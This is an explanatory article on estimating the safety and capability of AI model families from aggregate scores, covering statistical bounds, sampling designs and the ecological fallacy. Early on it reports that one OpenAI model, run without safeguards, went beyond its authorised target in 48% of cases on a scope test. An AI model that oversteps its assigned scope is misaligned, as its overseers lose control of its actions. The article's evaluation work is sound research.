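# Judging a family of AI models by an aggregate score when its members cannot each be tested

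## What a model family is, and what an aggregate score says about it

A model family is a set of AI models that share a developer's release series, a training recipe or a base model. A base model is one from which people make others by further training, compression or merging. Each model, in one fixed configuration, is a member of the family. A family can have anywhere from a handful of members to thousands, and evaluators usually test only a few. Developers, buyers and regulators who want to know how the rest behave often use an aggregate score, which is a single number for the whole family computed from the results of some or all members. It can be a sum, an average, a maximum or an estimate from a statistical model.

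How much we can infer about an untested member from an aggregate score depends on how similar the members are, how the evaluator chose which ones to test, and what conclusion the score has to support.

### Kinds of family

A language model consists of its weights (the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts) and the software that runs them. Members of a family can differ in either.

Developers commonly use one recipe to train models of several sizes. The Qwen2.5 series from the Chinese company Alibaba includes models with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested the official versions of both on 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The smaller model solved 83.5% of them and the larger 89.7%. Successive releases also form a series, and they can behave quite differently,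 as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's own test of whether its models stay within their assigned scope when a task is hard or impossible. Sol, running without the safeguards of the commercial product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at different stages. Meta has published Llama-3.2-1B at two such stages, before and after the training that makes it follow instructions.

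Once a model's weights are public, other people add members to its family, and many share them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. A fine-tuned derivative is a copy whose weights someone has changed by further training, for example on programming exercises. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the unchanged base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters of Llama-3.2-1B alone on 7 January 2026, along with 230 compressed copies and 25 merges, which mix the weights of two or more models.

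The compressed copies in that count come from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. All the other derivatives descend from two of those fine-tunes.

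The same weights count as a different member of the family when they have a different prompt, tools, safeguards or allowance of reasoning time, because any of these can change the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model its tasks and carries information from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier gain for Sol from the same sort of change. Reasoning levels are also treated separately in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots one model at several levels as several points.

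A shared origin can therefore mean a lot or a little. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. By that definition, neither of the two Qwen2.5 sizes derives from the other, and they scored 6 points apart. The two Astra configurations share every weight and scored 37 points apart. The tests differ, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that closely related models will score similarly. Laufer and colleagues did find that models in the same family resemble each other more than models paired at random, but they compared descriptive text such as licences, languages and task labels, which can match even when two models answer a dangerous request differently.

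### Why most members go untested

The simplest reason is that there are too many members. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 tagged fine-tunes and adapters of four small open models, but tested only 14 models, three of which were official versions used as reference points. Their benchmarks hold 12,538 prompts, so running every prompt on every derivative would have produced about 34 million answers, which would then need to be judged. Kahana and colleagues tested just over 2,000 members of four families, but they capped each family at 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, and many of those failed to download or run.

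Documentation does not make up for the missing tests. Kahana and colleagues looked for little-used models that beat every popular relative, and over 90% of the ones they found came with no published results on the task they were good at. Laufer and colleagues report that a derivative's model card, the page where its maker describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's.

Other members exist, but the evaluator cannot access them. Meta, for example, privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, a number that *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses as its reference case. A familiar name can also hide a different member. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a group of government-backed evaluation bodies,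 warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of quantisation or a faulty configuration, and that aggregate results may not reveal this. The evaluator would then be testing one member of the family and reporting the results under another's name. The guide recommends recording the model version, the provider and all the settings, and checking early results against published ones.

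A family also includes models that nobody has made yet. Granite's tree had five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, and someone could add a sixth. A contract or rule that covers "all derivatives" of a base model also covers those uploaded next year.

An evaluator with enough money can test a random sample of models from a long public list. Models that a company keeps private or that do not exist cannot be sampled, whatever the budget, so any statement about them relies on the assumption that they resemble the models on the list.

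### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each of which is one question or task. A capability measure records what a model can do, for instance the share of maths problems it solves. A risk measure records how much a model contributes, or could contribute, to harm. Some scores are both. For example, skill at breaking into computer systems is a capability that a regulator would also consider a risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

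The most important risk measure for families of open models is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, safety benchmarks are lists of requests for unsafe information or illegal advice, and an automatic evaluator, often itself a language model, judges each answer safe or unsafe. The verdict depends on the cutoff between the two. In *DataShield* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model fully complied with the harmful request, and grades of 4 and 5 count as harmful. Lowering the cutoff to 3 would either leave the rate unchanged or raise it, by an amount that may differ from model to model. Rates for several members therefore belong in one aggregate only if the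 same judge and cutoff produced all of them.

### Two operations called aggregation

Evaluators use "aggregation" both for averaging one model's results over many tasks and for combining results over many models. Leaderboards routinely average over tasks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used the plain mean of each model's accuracy on six benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute, has published statistical methods for estimating how uncertain such scores are, and illustrated them with 22 models on three benchmarks. A family's score comes from combining results over models, which is the harder problem. The results combined are usually task averages, so choices made in the averaging also affect the family's score.

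Weighting is one of those choices, and it can change which member of a family ranks higher even when their benchmark scores stay the same. GSM8K has 1,319 items, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, has 14,042. Suppose model X gets 90% on GSM8K and 60% on MMLU, while model Y gets 70% on both. If each benchmark counts equally, X scores 75% and Y scores 70%. If each item counts equally, X scores 62.6% and Y still scores 70%.

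An average over tasks can also hide a weakness in a single model, before any scores are combined across the family. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested how well 14 language models resist attacks aimed at different social groups. They found that the defence rate varied by up to 42% within the same model depending on the group. A single score for "identity hate" hides that variation, and so does a family average of those scores. A family can therefore look uniformly safe even if every member fails to resist attacks aimed at the same group.

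One published number can also combine both operations. If a developer privately tests several variants and submits the best, the leaderboard score is both a mean over benchmarks and a maximum over models, as Yang and Chen point out, but readers see only the mean.

### Three claims that an aggregate may have to support

A family-average claim is about the mean across members, for example that the models answer 2% of harmful requests on average. An every-member claim is that no member exceeds a limit, for example that none answers more than 5%. A named-member claim is about one identified model, tested or not. A hospital about to install a particular compressed copy needs a named-member claim and may have no interest in the rest of the family.

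The table gives harmful-answer rates for five invented members in two imaginary cases.

| Member | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, base model | 1% | 0% |
| B, compressed copy | 2% | 0% |
| C, fine-tune for programming | 2% | 0% |
| D, adapter for customer service | 2% | 1% |
| E, fine-tune for role-play | 3% | 9% |
| Mean of the five | 2% | 2% |

The family-average claim of 2% is true in both cases. The every-member claim with a limit of 5% is true in Case 1 but false in Case 2, because of E. A named-member claim with the same limit is true of B in both cases but of E only in Case 1. Because the mean is the same in both cases, someone who knows only the mean can't tell which case they are in.

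Testing most of the family may not help either. An evaluator who tests A to D and skips E finds an average of 1.75% in Case 1 and 0.25% in Case 2, so the family with the dangerous member looks safer. These numbers are contrived, and it would take data to find out whether real families contain members like E, and how often.

Evidence about aggregate scores must be assessed separately for each of the three claims. If an every-member claim is true, the matching named-member claim is true for each member of the family, but a true claim about B doesn't show that the same is true of E. A study showing that fine-tunes stay close to their base on average supports a family-average claim but may not support the other two.

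Even a claim about the family average depends on which average is used. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face, about thirty models, account for 95% of all downloads. If 96% of the use in Case 2 falls on A and 1% on each of the others, the average over requests is 0.1% rather than 2%. The average over requests is better for estimating how much harm ordinary use will do, but a low value does not rule out harm from someone who wants harmful answers and is free to download E.

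These readings can be far apart on a capability measure, as they were for the models Kahana and colleagues tested from the family of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative of the 1B model. Over 100 random draws, a member scored 60.1% on average across five benchmarks, while the best official version scored 71.3% and the best member 74.7%. On maths alone, the best official version scored 83.2% and an obscure fine-tune 96.0%, a gap far too wide to be chance on 500 questions. "About 60%" would fairly describe the tested models as a group, but it would be 11 points too low for the best official version.

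## What a sum or an average can prove about one member

Suppose someone has tested every member of a family but published only the total or mean harmful-answer rate. An evaluator then knows that figure exactly, and arithmetic limits how bad any one member can be. (Estimating the mean from a sample would add error.) These limits hold for any family, but in a large one they are usually too loose to help someone who is about to install one particular model.

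### Adding up the risks

Suppose a family's $n$ members have harmful-answer rates $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$, which add up to $S$. The rates of all members except the first add up to $S - r_1$. No rate is negative, so $S - r_1 \ge 0$, and therefore $r_1 \le S$. The same argument applies to every other member. In Case 1 of the invented five-member family above, the rates add up to 10%, so no member's rate can exceed 10%.

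If $S$ is no higher than the limit for a single model, the every-member claim follows. Otherwise, one member might account for the whole sum, and no argument from $S$ alone can prove the claim, since $S$ is 10% in both Case 1 and Case 2.

Large families nearly always fail this test. For 1,000 adapters and a limit of 5%, the sum stays within the limit only if the mean is at most 0.005%, or one harmful answer in 20,000. If the mean is 2%, the sum is 2,000 percentage points. The resulting bound of 2,000% on each adapter is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%.

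The argument also works only if risks can't be negative. An evaluator might instead record the change in each derivative's rate from its base model's. If one derivative's rate rises by 40 points and forty others each fall by 1 point, the changes sum to zero.

It is much easier to disprove that every member stays within a limit than to prove it. At least one member must score at or above the mean, so if the mean is above the limit, some member is too, though the mean doesn't show which one.

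### How many members can be bad

Even when a mean cannot rule out a bad member, it limits how many there can be. Suppose 1,000 adapters answer 2% of harmful requests on average, so their rates add up to 2,000 percentage points. No rate is below zero, so the adapters with rates of 10% or more cannot account for more than 2,000 points, and there can be at most 2,000 / 10 = 200 of them. In general, if the mean is $\mu$, the share of members with a rate of at least $a$ is at most $\mu / a$, which is Markov's inequality. This bound can't be tightened without further information, because if 200 adapters answer 10% of harmful requests and 800 answer none, the mean is exactly 2%.

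The same figure means that someone who picks one of the 1,000 adapters at random has at most a 20% chance of getting one that reaches 10%. This limit does not apply to a hospital that picks an adapter because it is good at summarising patient notes, since that choice is not random.

The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) adds a good deal. It is about 0.6 points in Case 1 and 3.5 points in Case 2, so it separates two families that have the same mean. To turn it into a bound, write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $t$ for the distance above the mean that matters, here 10 − 2 = 8 points. Add some positive constant $c$ to every member's deviation from the mean and square the result. The deviations average zero and their squares average $\sigma^2$, so the new squares average $\sigma^2 + c^2$. A member at least $t$ above the mean has a new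 square of at least $(t + c)^2$. Squares are never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to them, and the share of such members is at most $(\sigma^2 + c^2)/(t + c)^2$. That is true for any positive $c$, and $c = \sigma^2/t$ gives the lowest value:

$$\text{share of members at least } t \text{ above the mean} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

This is Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) notes that Cantelli's result apparently goes back to Chebyshev, who had probably proved Markov's inequality as well. With a standard deviation of 2 points, at most 4/68 of the adapters, or one in 17, can reach 10%, which is at most 58 of the 1,000.

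| Harmful-answer rate | Most adapters that can reach it, given a mean of 2% | The same, given also a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 58 |
| 20% | 100 | 12 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 70% | 28 | 0 |

The bottom row applies to every member, but its bound is weak. Setting the number of offenders to one in Cantelli's inequality shows that no member can be more than $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}$ above the mean, a result named after the economist Paul Samuelson. Here the limit is 65.2%, which a family can reach with one adapter at 65.2% and the other 999 at about 1.94% each. To guarantee from the mean and standard deviation alone that none of the 1,000 exceeds 10%, the evaluator would need a standard deviation of at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

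*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof of Cantelli's inequality and shows that only one distribution reaches the limit exactly. In the example, that distribution is a family where one member in 17 has a rate of 10% and the other 16 have 1.5%. The work came out of quality control, where a manufacturer wants to know the largest share of products that could fall outside specification.

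An assumption about the shape of the distribution can tighten the limit considerably. If the rates have a single peak, Ion and colleagues multiply the Cantelli limit by 4/9, which leaves at most 26 adapters at 10% or above. But a few dozen adapters trained to answer everything would form a second peak, and those are the members the evaluator is worried about. Assuming symmetry would be worse. Rates that are symmetric around 2% and never negative can't exceed 4%, so the assumption alone would rule out the dangerous adapter.

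Suppose that all 1,000 adapters have a rate of 2% and someone replaces one of them with an adapter that answers every harmful request. The mean rises by 98/1,000, or about 0.1 point, which a report that rounds to whole percentages would not show. The standard deviation rises from zero to 3.1 points, which makes the change much easier to detect. But computing the exact standard deviation requires every member's score, and anyone who has those scores can look up the highest. The bound is therefore mostly useful to readers of a published summary. An evaluator who estimates the standard deviation from only the tested members may miss the adapter that makes it large.

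### When the total is the right number

For some decisions the total is exactly what matters. A company that hosts a family of models may want to know how much harm they will do in a year. If people use member $i$ on $u_i$ occasions, and each use does an expected harm $h_i$, the total expected harm is

$$H = u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2 + \cdots + u_n h_n$$

Expected values add up even when the members fail together, for instance because one trick defeats the safeguards of all of them. (Failing together does make a very bad year more likely, which the expected total conceals.)

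Suppose the members in Case 2 receive one million harmful requests a year, split as before (96% to A, 1% to each of the others), and every harmful answer counts as one unit of harm. Member D gives 100 harmful answers and E gives 900, so the total is 1,000, but an estimate from the plain mean would be 20,000. The plain mean gives the right total only when use and harm are uncorrelated across members. If some answers do more damage than others, $h_i$ has to include severity as well as frequency.

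The sum bound also applies to this total and is more useful here. No member can produce more harmful answers than the total, so $u_i h_i \le H$, and dividing by use gives $h_i \le H/u_i$. For A this means a harmful-answer rate of at most 1,000/960,000, or about 0.1%, which would satisfy most buyers. For E it means at most 1,000/10,000, or 10%, and E's actual rate is 9%. A use-weighted total can therefore support a strong claim about a named model if it is heavily used, but almost none if it is rarely used. If E received only 100 of the million requests and the rest of its share went to A, the total would fall to 109 harmful answers. E's rate would still be 9%, but the bound on it would be 109%, which rules nothing out.

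How often people use each model can also change after the evaluator computes the total. If people looking for harmful answers learn about E and send it 100,000 requests, it will give them 9,000 harmful answers, nine times the original total for the whole family. The host can update the total by watching its own traffic, but a developer that has released its weights usually can't, because it doesn't see how often people run each derivative.

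### Relations between averages

People also compare families to look for patterns, for example that families of larger models are safer. But a pattern among groups can badly mislead us about their individual members, as the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in 1950. His paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across individual people with correlations across the areas they lived in. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

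| Correlation with illiteracy | Between individuals | Between states | Between nine large regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The averages exaggerate a weak relation between race and illiteracy, and they reverse the relation between birthplace and illiteracy. People born abroad were more likely to be illiterate, yet states with more of them had less illiteracy. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and corrected the state-level correlation for birthplace from −0.526 to −0.46, which is still negative. Drawing conclusions about individuals from relations between groups later became known as the ecological fallacy.

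Group averages don't show who has which combination of traits. In Robinson's figures for New England, about 76,000 of the people aged ten and over were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black people from none to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a critique of a study that drew on county averages, makes the same point with sixteen hypothetical individuals in four groups. The correlation between two variables is 0.998 across the group means and −0.072 across the individuals.

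This example of a matching error about models uses invented numbers. Each cell gives a model's size in billions of weights and its harmful-answer rate.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1: 8% | 3: 9% | 5: 10% | 3: 9% |
| Q | 5: 5% | 7: 6% | 9: 7% | 7: 6% |
| R | 9: 2% | 11: 3% | 13: 4% | 11: 3% |

The correlation between size and the rate is −1 across the family means, where larger models are safer, but +1 within each family, where larger models are less safe. A buyer who picks the largest member of family R for safety gets a rate of 4%, although another member of that family has a rate of 2%. This pattern could arise if the developers of larger models also spend more on safety training, so that the difference between families comes from the developer rather than from size.

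Pooling all nine models doesn't reveal the problem either, since their overall correlation is −0.71. Robinson's equation, rearranged, shows where that figure comes from:

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_w$ is the average correlation within groups. Each $\eta$ measures how strongly a variable clusters by group, and its square is the share of that variable's variance that lies between groups. In the example, 80% of the variance in size and 90% of the variance in harmful-answer rates lie between families. The between-family correlation therefore gets a weight of 0.85, while the within-family correlation, which a buyer choosing within a family needs, gets only 0.14.

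### PAC-Bayes bounds

Learning theory treats averages over many predictors more formally, but it has the same difficulty with single ones. A predictor is any rule that turns an input into an output, so each member of a model family is one. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high probability and up to a margin. The uncertainty comes from the requests, because the evaluator has tested the members on a limited number of them, drawn independently from some source, and wants to know the members' rates over everything that source could produce.

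*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) begins with a finite list of $M$ predictors, all tested on the same $n$ examples. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the true risk of every predictor on the list is at most its observed risk plus $\sqrt{\ln(M/\varepsilon)/(2n)}$. The margin depends on $M$ because the proof adds up the chances that each predictor's test result is misleading. With 5,000 requests and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.7 points for one adapter chosen in advance and 3.1 points for all 1,000 together. Covering every adapter therefore widens the margin by only 1.4 points, but it requires testing all of them.

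This approach breaks down when the list is infinite, as it is for all the settings that a neural network's weights could take. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of predictors with a measure of how far the evaluator's final choice departs from a starting point. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, give a classic version, due to David McAllester. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the test requests, for all distributions $Q$ at once,

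$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,R_D(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

In this formula, $h$ is a predictor, $D$ is the source of the requests, and $S$ is the set of $m$ requests in the test. $R_D(h)$ is the predictor's true risk and $R_S(h)$ is its observed risk. The prior $P$ is a set of weights over the predictors that the evaluator fixes before seeing any results. The posterior $Q$ is another set of weights over the predictors, which may depend on the results. $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}$ is the average over predictors weighted by $Q$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ differs more from $P$.

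For the same 1,000 adapters, with equal prior weights, 5,000 requests and $\delta$ = 0.05, the KL term is zero if $Q$ also weights them equally, and the margin is 2.8 points. An observed average of 2% then guarantees a true average of at most 4.8%. If an evaluator looks at the results and keeps only the best 500, the KL term is ln 2 and the margin rises to 2.9 points. If the evaluator keeps a single adapter, the KL term is ln 1,000 and the margin is 3.9 points. That last guarantee is about one named adapter, but it is calculated from that adapter's own test result and doesn't use the family average.

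Even this method fails when the range of predictors is continuous. If $P$ spreads its weight smoothly over the range, a $Q$ concentrated on one point has an infinite KL term, so the bound guarantees nothing. Leblanc and Germain (2025) explain in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that the classical guarantee covers the expected risk of a predictor drawn at random. Anyone who relies on it must therefore keep drawing predictors at random while the system is in use, although most people want to deploy one fixed model.

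Derandomised bounds are meant to fill this gap. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces one kind, called disintegrated bounds, to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007. The evaluator fixes a procedure that turns test results into a distribution $Q_S$, draws one predictor from it and keeps that one. The guarantee then holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draws of both the requests and the predictor. Viallard and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 examples and $\delta$ = 0.05, their version adds only about 0.002 to the limit on the divergence between observed and true risk. They expect it to be looser than an earlier bound by Rivasplata and colleagues, but easier to use in training, because the earlier bound depends on a quantity that can vary a lot from one draw to the next.

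Leblanc and Germain present a more general way to derive guarantees for single predictors and apply it to majority votes, in which many predictors vote on each answer. Their bounds are up to twice as tight as popular alternatives, though accuracy is sometimes lower. A majority vote is a single fixed predictor, but it is a new one built from the voters, and a guarantee about it does not carry over to any of them.

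Even a disintegrated bound does not give the hospital what it needs. If $Q_S$ weights 1,000 adapters equally and $\delta$ is 0.05, up to 50 on average can violate the bound, and the hospital's adapter may be among them, since the hospital did not pick it at random. The bound also includes $R_S(h)$, the adapter's observed risk, so someone has to test that adapter first. PAC-Bayes theory extends a model's test results to untested requests, but not to untested models.

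## Testing a sample of members, a share of the questions, or a pool

An evaluator who can't afford to run the full test on every member of a family can run it on a few members, or put a few of the questions to every member. Blood laboratories save money by mixing samples from many people and testing the mixture, but there is no obvious way to mix models. These three designs support different claims.

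### A random sample of members

Call a member bad if its harmful-answer rate exceeds some limit, and clean otherwise. If a share $q$ of the family is bad, a member picked at random is clean with probability $1-q$, and $n$ random picks from a large family are all clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. That probability is tiny when $q$ is large, so a clean sample is evidence that $q$ is small. For a bound with 95% confidence, set the probability to 5% and solve for $q$:

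$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When every member of a random sample tests clean, the result puts an upper bound on the share of bad members in the family. If the true share were higher than the bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. The bound is about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ members, which gives 5% for 59 clean members and 1% for 299. Han and Takahashi tested 14 models, and even if those had been picked at random and were all clean, the bound would be about 19%. The size of the family hardly matters, so 59 clean members give nearly the same bound for 10,000 adapters as for 1,000. A single bad member among the 59 raises the bound to 7.8%.

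This zero-failure bound is much tighter than the bound from a published mean. When the mean was 2%, Markov's inequality allowed up to 200 of 1,000 adapters to have a rate of 10% or more. If 59 randomly chosen adapters all stay below 10%, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 50 of the 1,000 reach 10%.

The family could still contain 50 bad adapters, so the sample can't support a claim about every member. If only one of the 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 59 misses it 94% of the time, and the evaluator would have to test 950 adapters to have a 95% chance of finding it. The sample can support a claim about the family average. If the standard deviation across members is 2 points, the mean of 59 members has a standard error of about 0.26 points. For a named member outside the sample, the evaluator can say only that it comes from a family where at most 5% are bad, which is of little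 use to a hospital that chose that member for some special feature.

The bound also holds only if the test detects every bad member. If it detects only 80% of them, the evaluator has to divide the 5% bound by 0.8, which raises it to about 6.2%. Short tests are a common reason for missing bad members. The same formula applies to requests, so a member that gives no harmful answer to 59 random requests could still give harmful answers to 5% of all requests.

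### Popular members are not a random sample

Evaluators often pick the most downloaded or well-documented members. The derivation then fails, because $(1-q)^n$ is the chance of a clean sample only if bad members are as likely to be picked as clean ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adapters have proper documentation and none of these is bad, while 180 of the other 900 are. An evaluator who tests 59 documented adapters finds nothing wrong and reports that at most 5% of the family is bad, when the true share is 18%. A random sample of 59 from the whole family would miss every bad adapter less than once in 100,000 tries. Testing all 100 documented adapters wouldn't help, because the bad ones could not be selected. The same error occurs on a smaller scale when an evaluator replaces a member that fails to download with one that works, because the bound then covers only the members that work.

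Stratified sampling corrects this if the evaluator has a list of the family's members. The evaluator divides the list into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's result by that stratum's share of the family. In the example, a sample of 30 documented adapters might include no bad ones, and a sample of 30 undocumented adapters might include 6, or 20%. The raw share of bad adapters is 6 in 60, or 10%, but the weighted share is 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 20% = 18%.

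Unequal chances of selection are therefore harmless as long as the evaluator knows them and none is zero. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, tests extra schools with high concentrations of pupils from certain racial and ethnic groups and samples pupils in very small private schools at a lower rate. It then uses weights to correct for both.

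Stratifying also ensures that small, risky groups get tested. If only 20 of 1,000 adapters are for role-play, a simple random sample of 59 includes none of them about 29% of the time. An evaluator who makes them a stratum can test all 20 and find out whether the claim holds for every member of that stratum. The total sample is larger, however, since a 5% bound within each of five strata requires 59 clean members from each, or 295 in all. Weighting cannot make up for a stratum that the evaluator cannot sample, such as a company's private variants.

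### Giving each member part of the test

An evaluator who wants only the family average can also give each member only some of the questions. NAEP does this with pupils, in a design known as matrix sampling. *Student Booklet Spiral Design* (2009), from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the survey, illustrates the design with five blocks of questions, A to E, spread over ten booklets of two blocks each. Every pair of blocks appears together in exactly one booklet, and every block comes first in two booklets and second in two others, so no block benefits from its position. NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* splits the sample of pupils into ten equivalent groups, one for each booklet. Each pupil spends about an hour and a half on the survey.

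AIR's *BIB Spiraling* explains that before 1984 NAEP used a simpler version, in which all pupils in a session took the same booklet. The newer version also lets analysts study how results on any two blocks are related, because some pupils take both.

A pupil answers too few questions for a reliable individual score, as NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions* acknowledges, so NAEP reports on groups. Group results can be accurate because one pupil's lucky guess and another's careless slip tend to cancel out. Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, gives an approximate formula for the standard error of a group's mean ability:

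$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\sigma_\theta$ is the spread of their true abilities, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise from using a short test, which halves when the number of questions doubles. Adding people reduces both sources of error, while adding questions reduces only the noise. In Jewsbury's simulations, 1,000 people answering one question each gave a more precise mean than 100 people answering 40 each. A standard error of 0.05 (where the standard deviation of ability is 1) takes about 500 people with 10 questions each, or about 400 people with 100 questions each, which requires eight times as many answers.

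Jewsbury, who works at the language-learning company Duolingo, also tried this on real answers from NAEP's 2005 mathematics test for 13- and 14-year-olds. He took 9,542 pupils who had answered at least 30 questions, repeatedly drew smaller samples of pupils and questions, and compared the estimated means with those from the full data. Across six groupings of pupils, the average error never exceeded 0.010, even with one question per pupil. The method requires knowing in advance how hard each question is, and it assumes that abilities follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Jewsbury warns that with one question per person, the estimates depend almost entirely on this assumption.

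The design is easy to apply to models. The 1,000 adapters in the earlier example have a mean harmful-answer rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose the evaluator can collect 5,000 answers. If five random adapters answer 1,000 requests each, the estimated family average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, nearly all of it from the random choice of adapters. If all 1,000 adapters answer five requests each, the standard error is about 0.2 points. Each adapter should get its own random draw of requests, because if they all answered the same five, the result would depend heavily on which five were chosen.

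The design is less efficient for models than for pupils, though. In NAEP the main constraint is the pupil's time, whereas an evaluator of open models has to download and load each one before it can answer anything. Testing a thousand adapters with five requests each may therefore take far longer than testing five adapters with a thousand requests each. The design makes most sense where switching between models is quick, for example with small adapters that load onto the same base model.

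Testing each adapter on five harmful requests supports a claim about the family's average, but neither of the other two claims. An adapter that fulfils 10% of harmful requests has a 59% chance of giving five harmless answers, and one that fulfils half of them still has a 3% chance.

### Plausible values

The spread within a family is harder to estimate from short tests than the mean. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy show why with simulated basketball players who take ten free throws each. The true success rates of the 20 players from one school have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, but their scores from ten throws have a standard deviation of 17.57, because luck adds to the real differences. The best estimate for each player combines the player's own score with the school's average (a form of partial pooling), but these estimates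 have a standard deviation of only 5.01, because the method pulls everyone towards the average.

Plausible values avoid both errors. The analyst estimates a distribution of likely success rates for each player and draws a value from it at random. Two sets of draws had standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0, close to the true spread. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* describes how NAEP draws twenty values for each pupil. Analysts calculate a statistic from each set of draws and average the results. Averaging each pupil's draws first would shrink the spread again.

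The choice matters a great deal when counting extreme cases. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many players have a true success rate above 70%, and assumes a normal curve centered on 50%. The true standard deviation gives 1.8% of players, the plausible values about 2.3%, the raw scores 13%, and the best estimates practically none. Similarly, an evaluator who used the best estimate for each member of a model family to count how many exceed a limit would find too few.

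A plausible value is partly a random number, and von Davier and colleagues call such values unsuitable as scores for individual pupils. Plausible values also reproduce whatever shape of distribution the analyst has assumed. If a dozen adapters in a thousand were trained to answer everything, values drawn using five requests per adapter and an assumed normal curve would blend that dozen into the rest of the distribution.

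### Sparse tests of language models

No published study seems to use matrix sampling to estimate the average score of a model family. The closest work uses incomplete tables of results to score individual models.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) tests each new model on a random share of the prompts. An algorithm predicts the missing scores from other models' results, then uses the new model's actual scores to correct the predictions. If the predicted scores average 80% over all prompts, but the model scored an average of 3 points below the predictions on the prompts it answered, the estimate is 77%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. Confidence intervals were up to 30% narrower than with the standard method.

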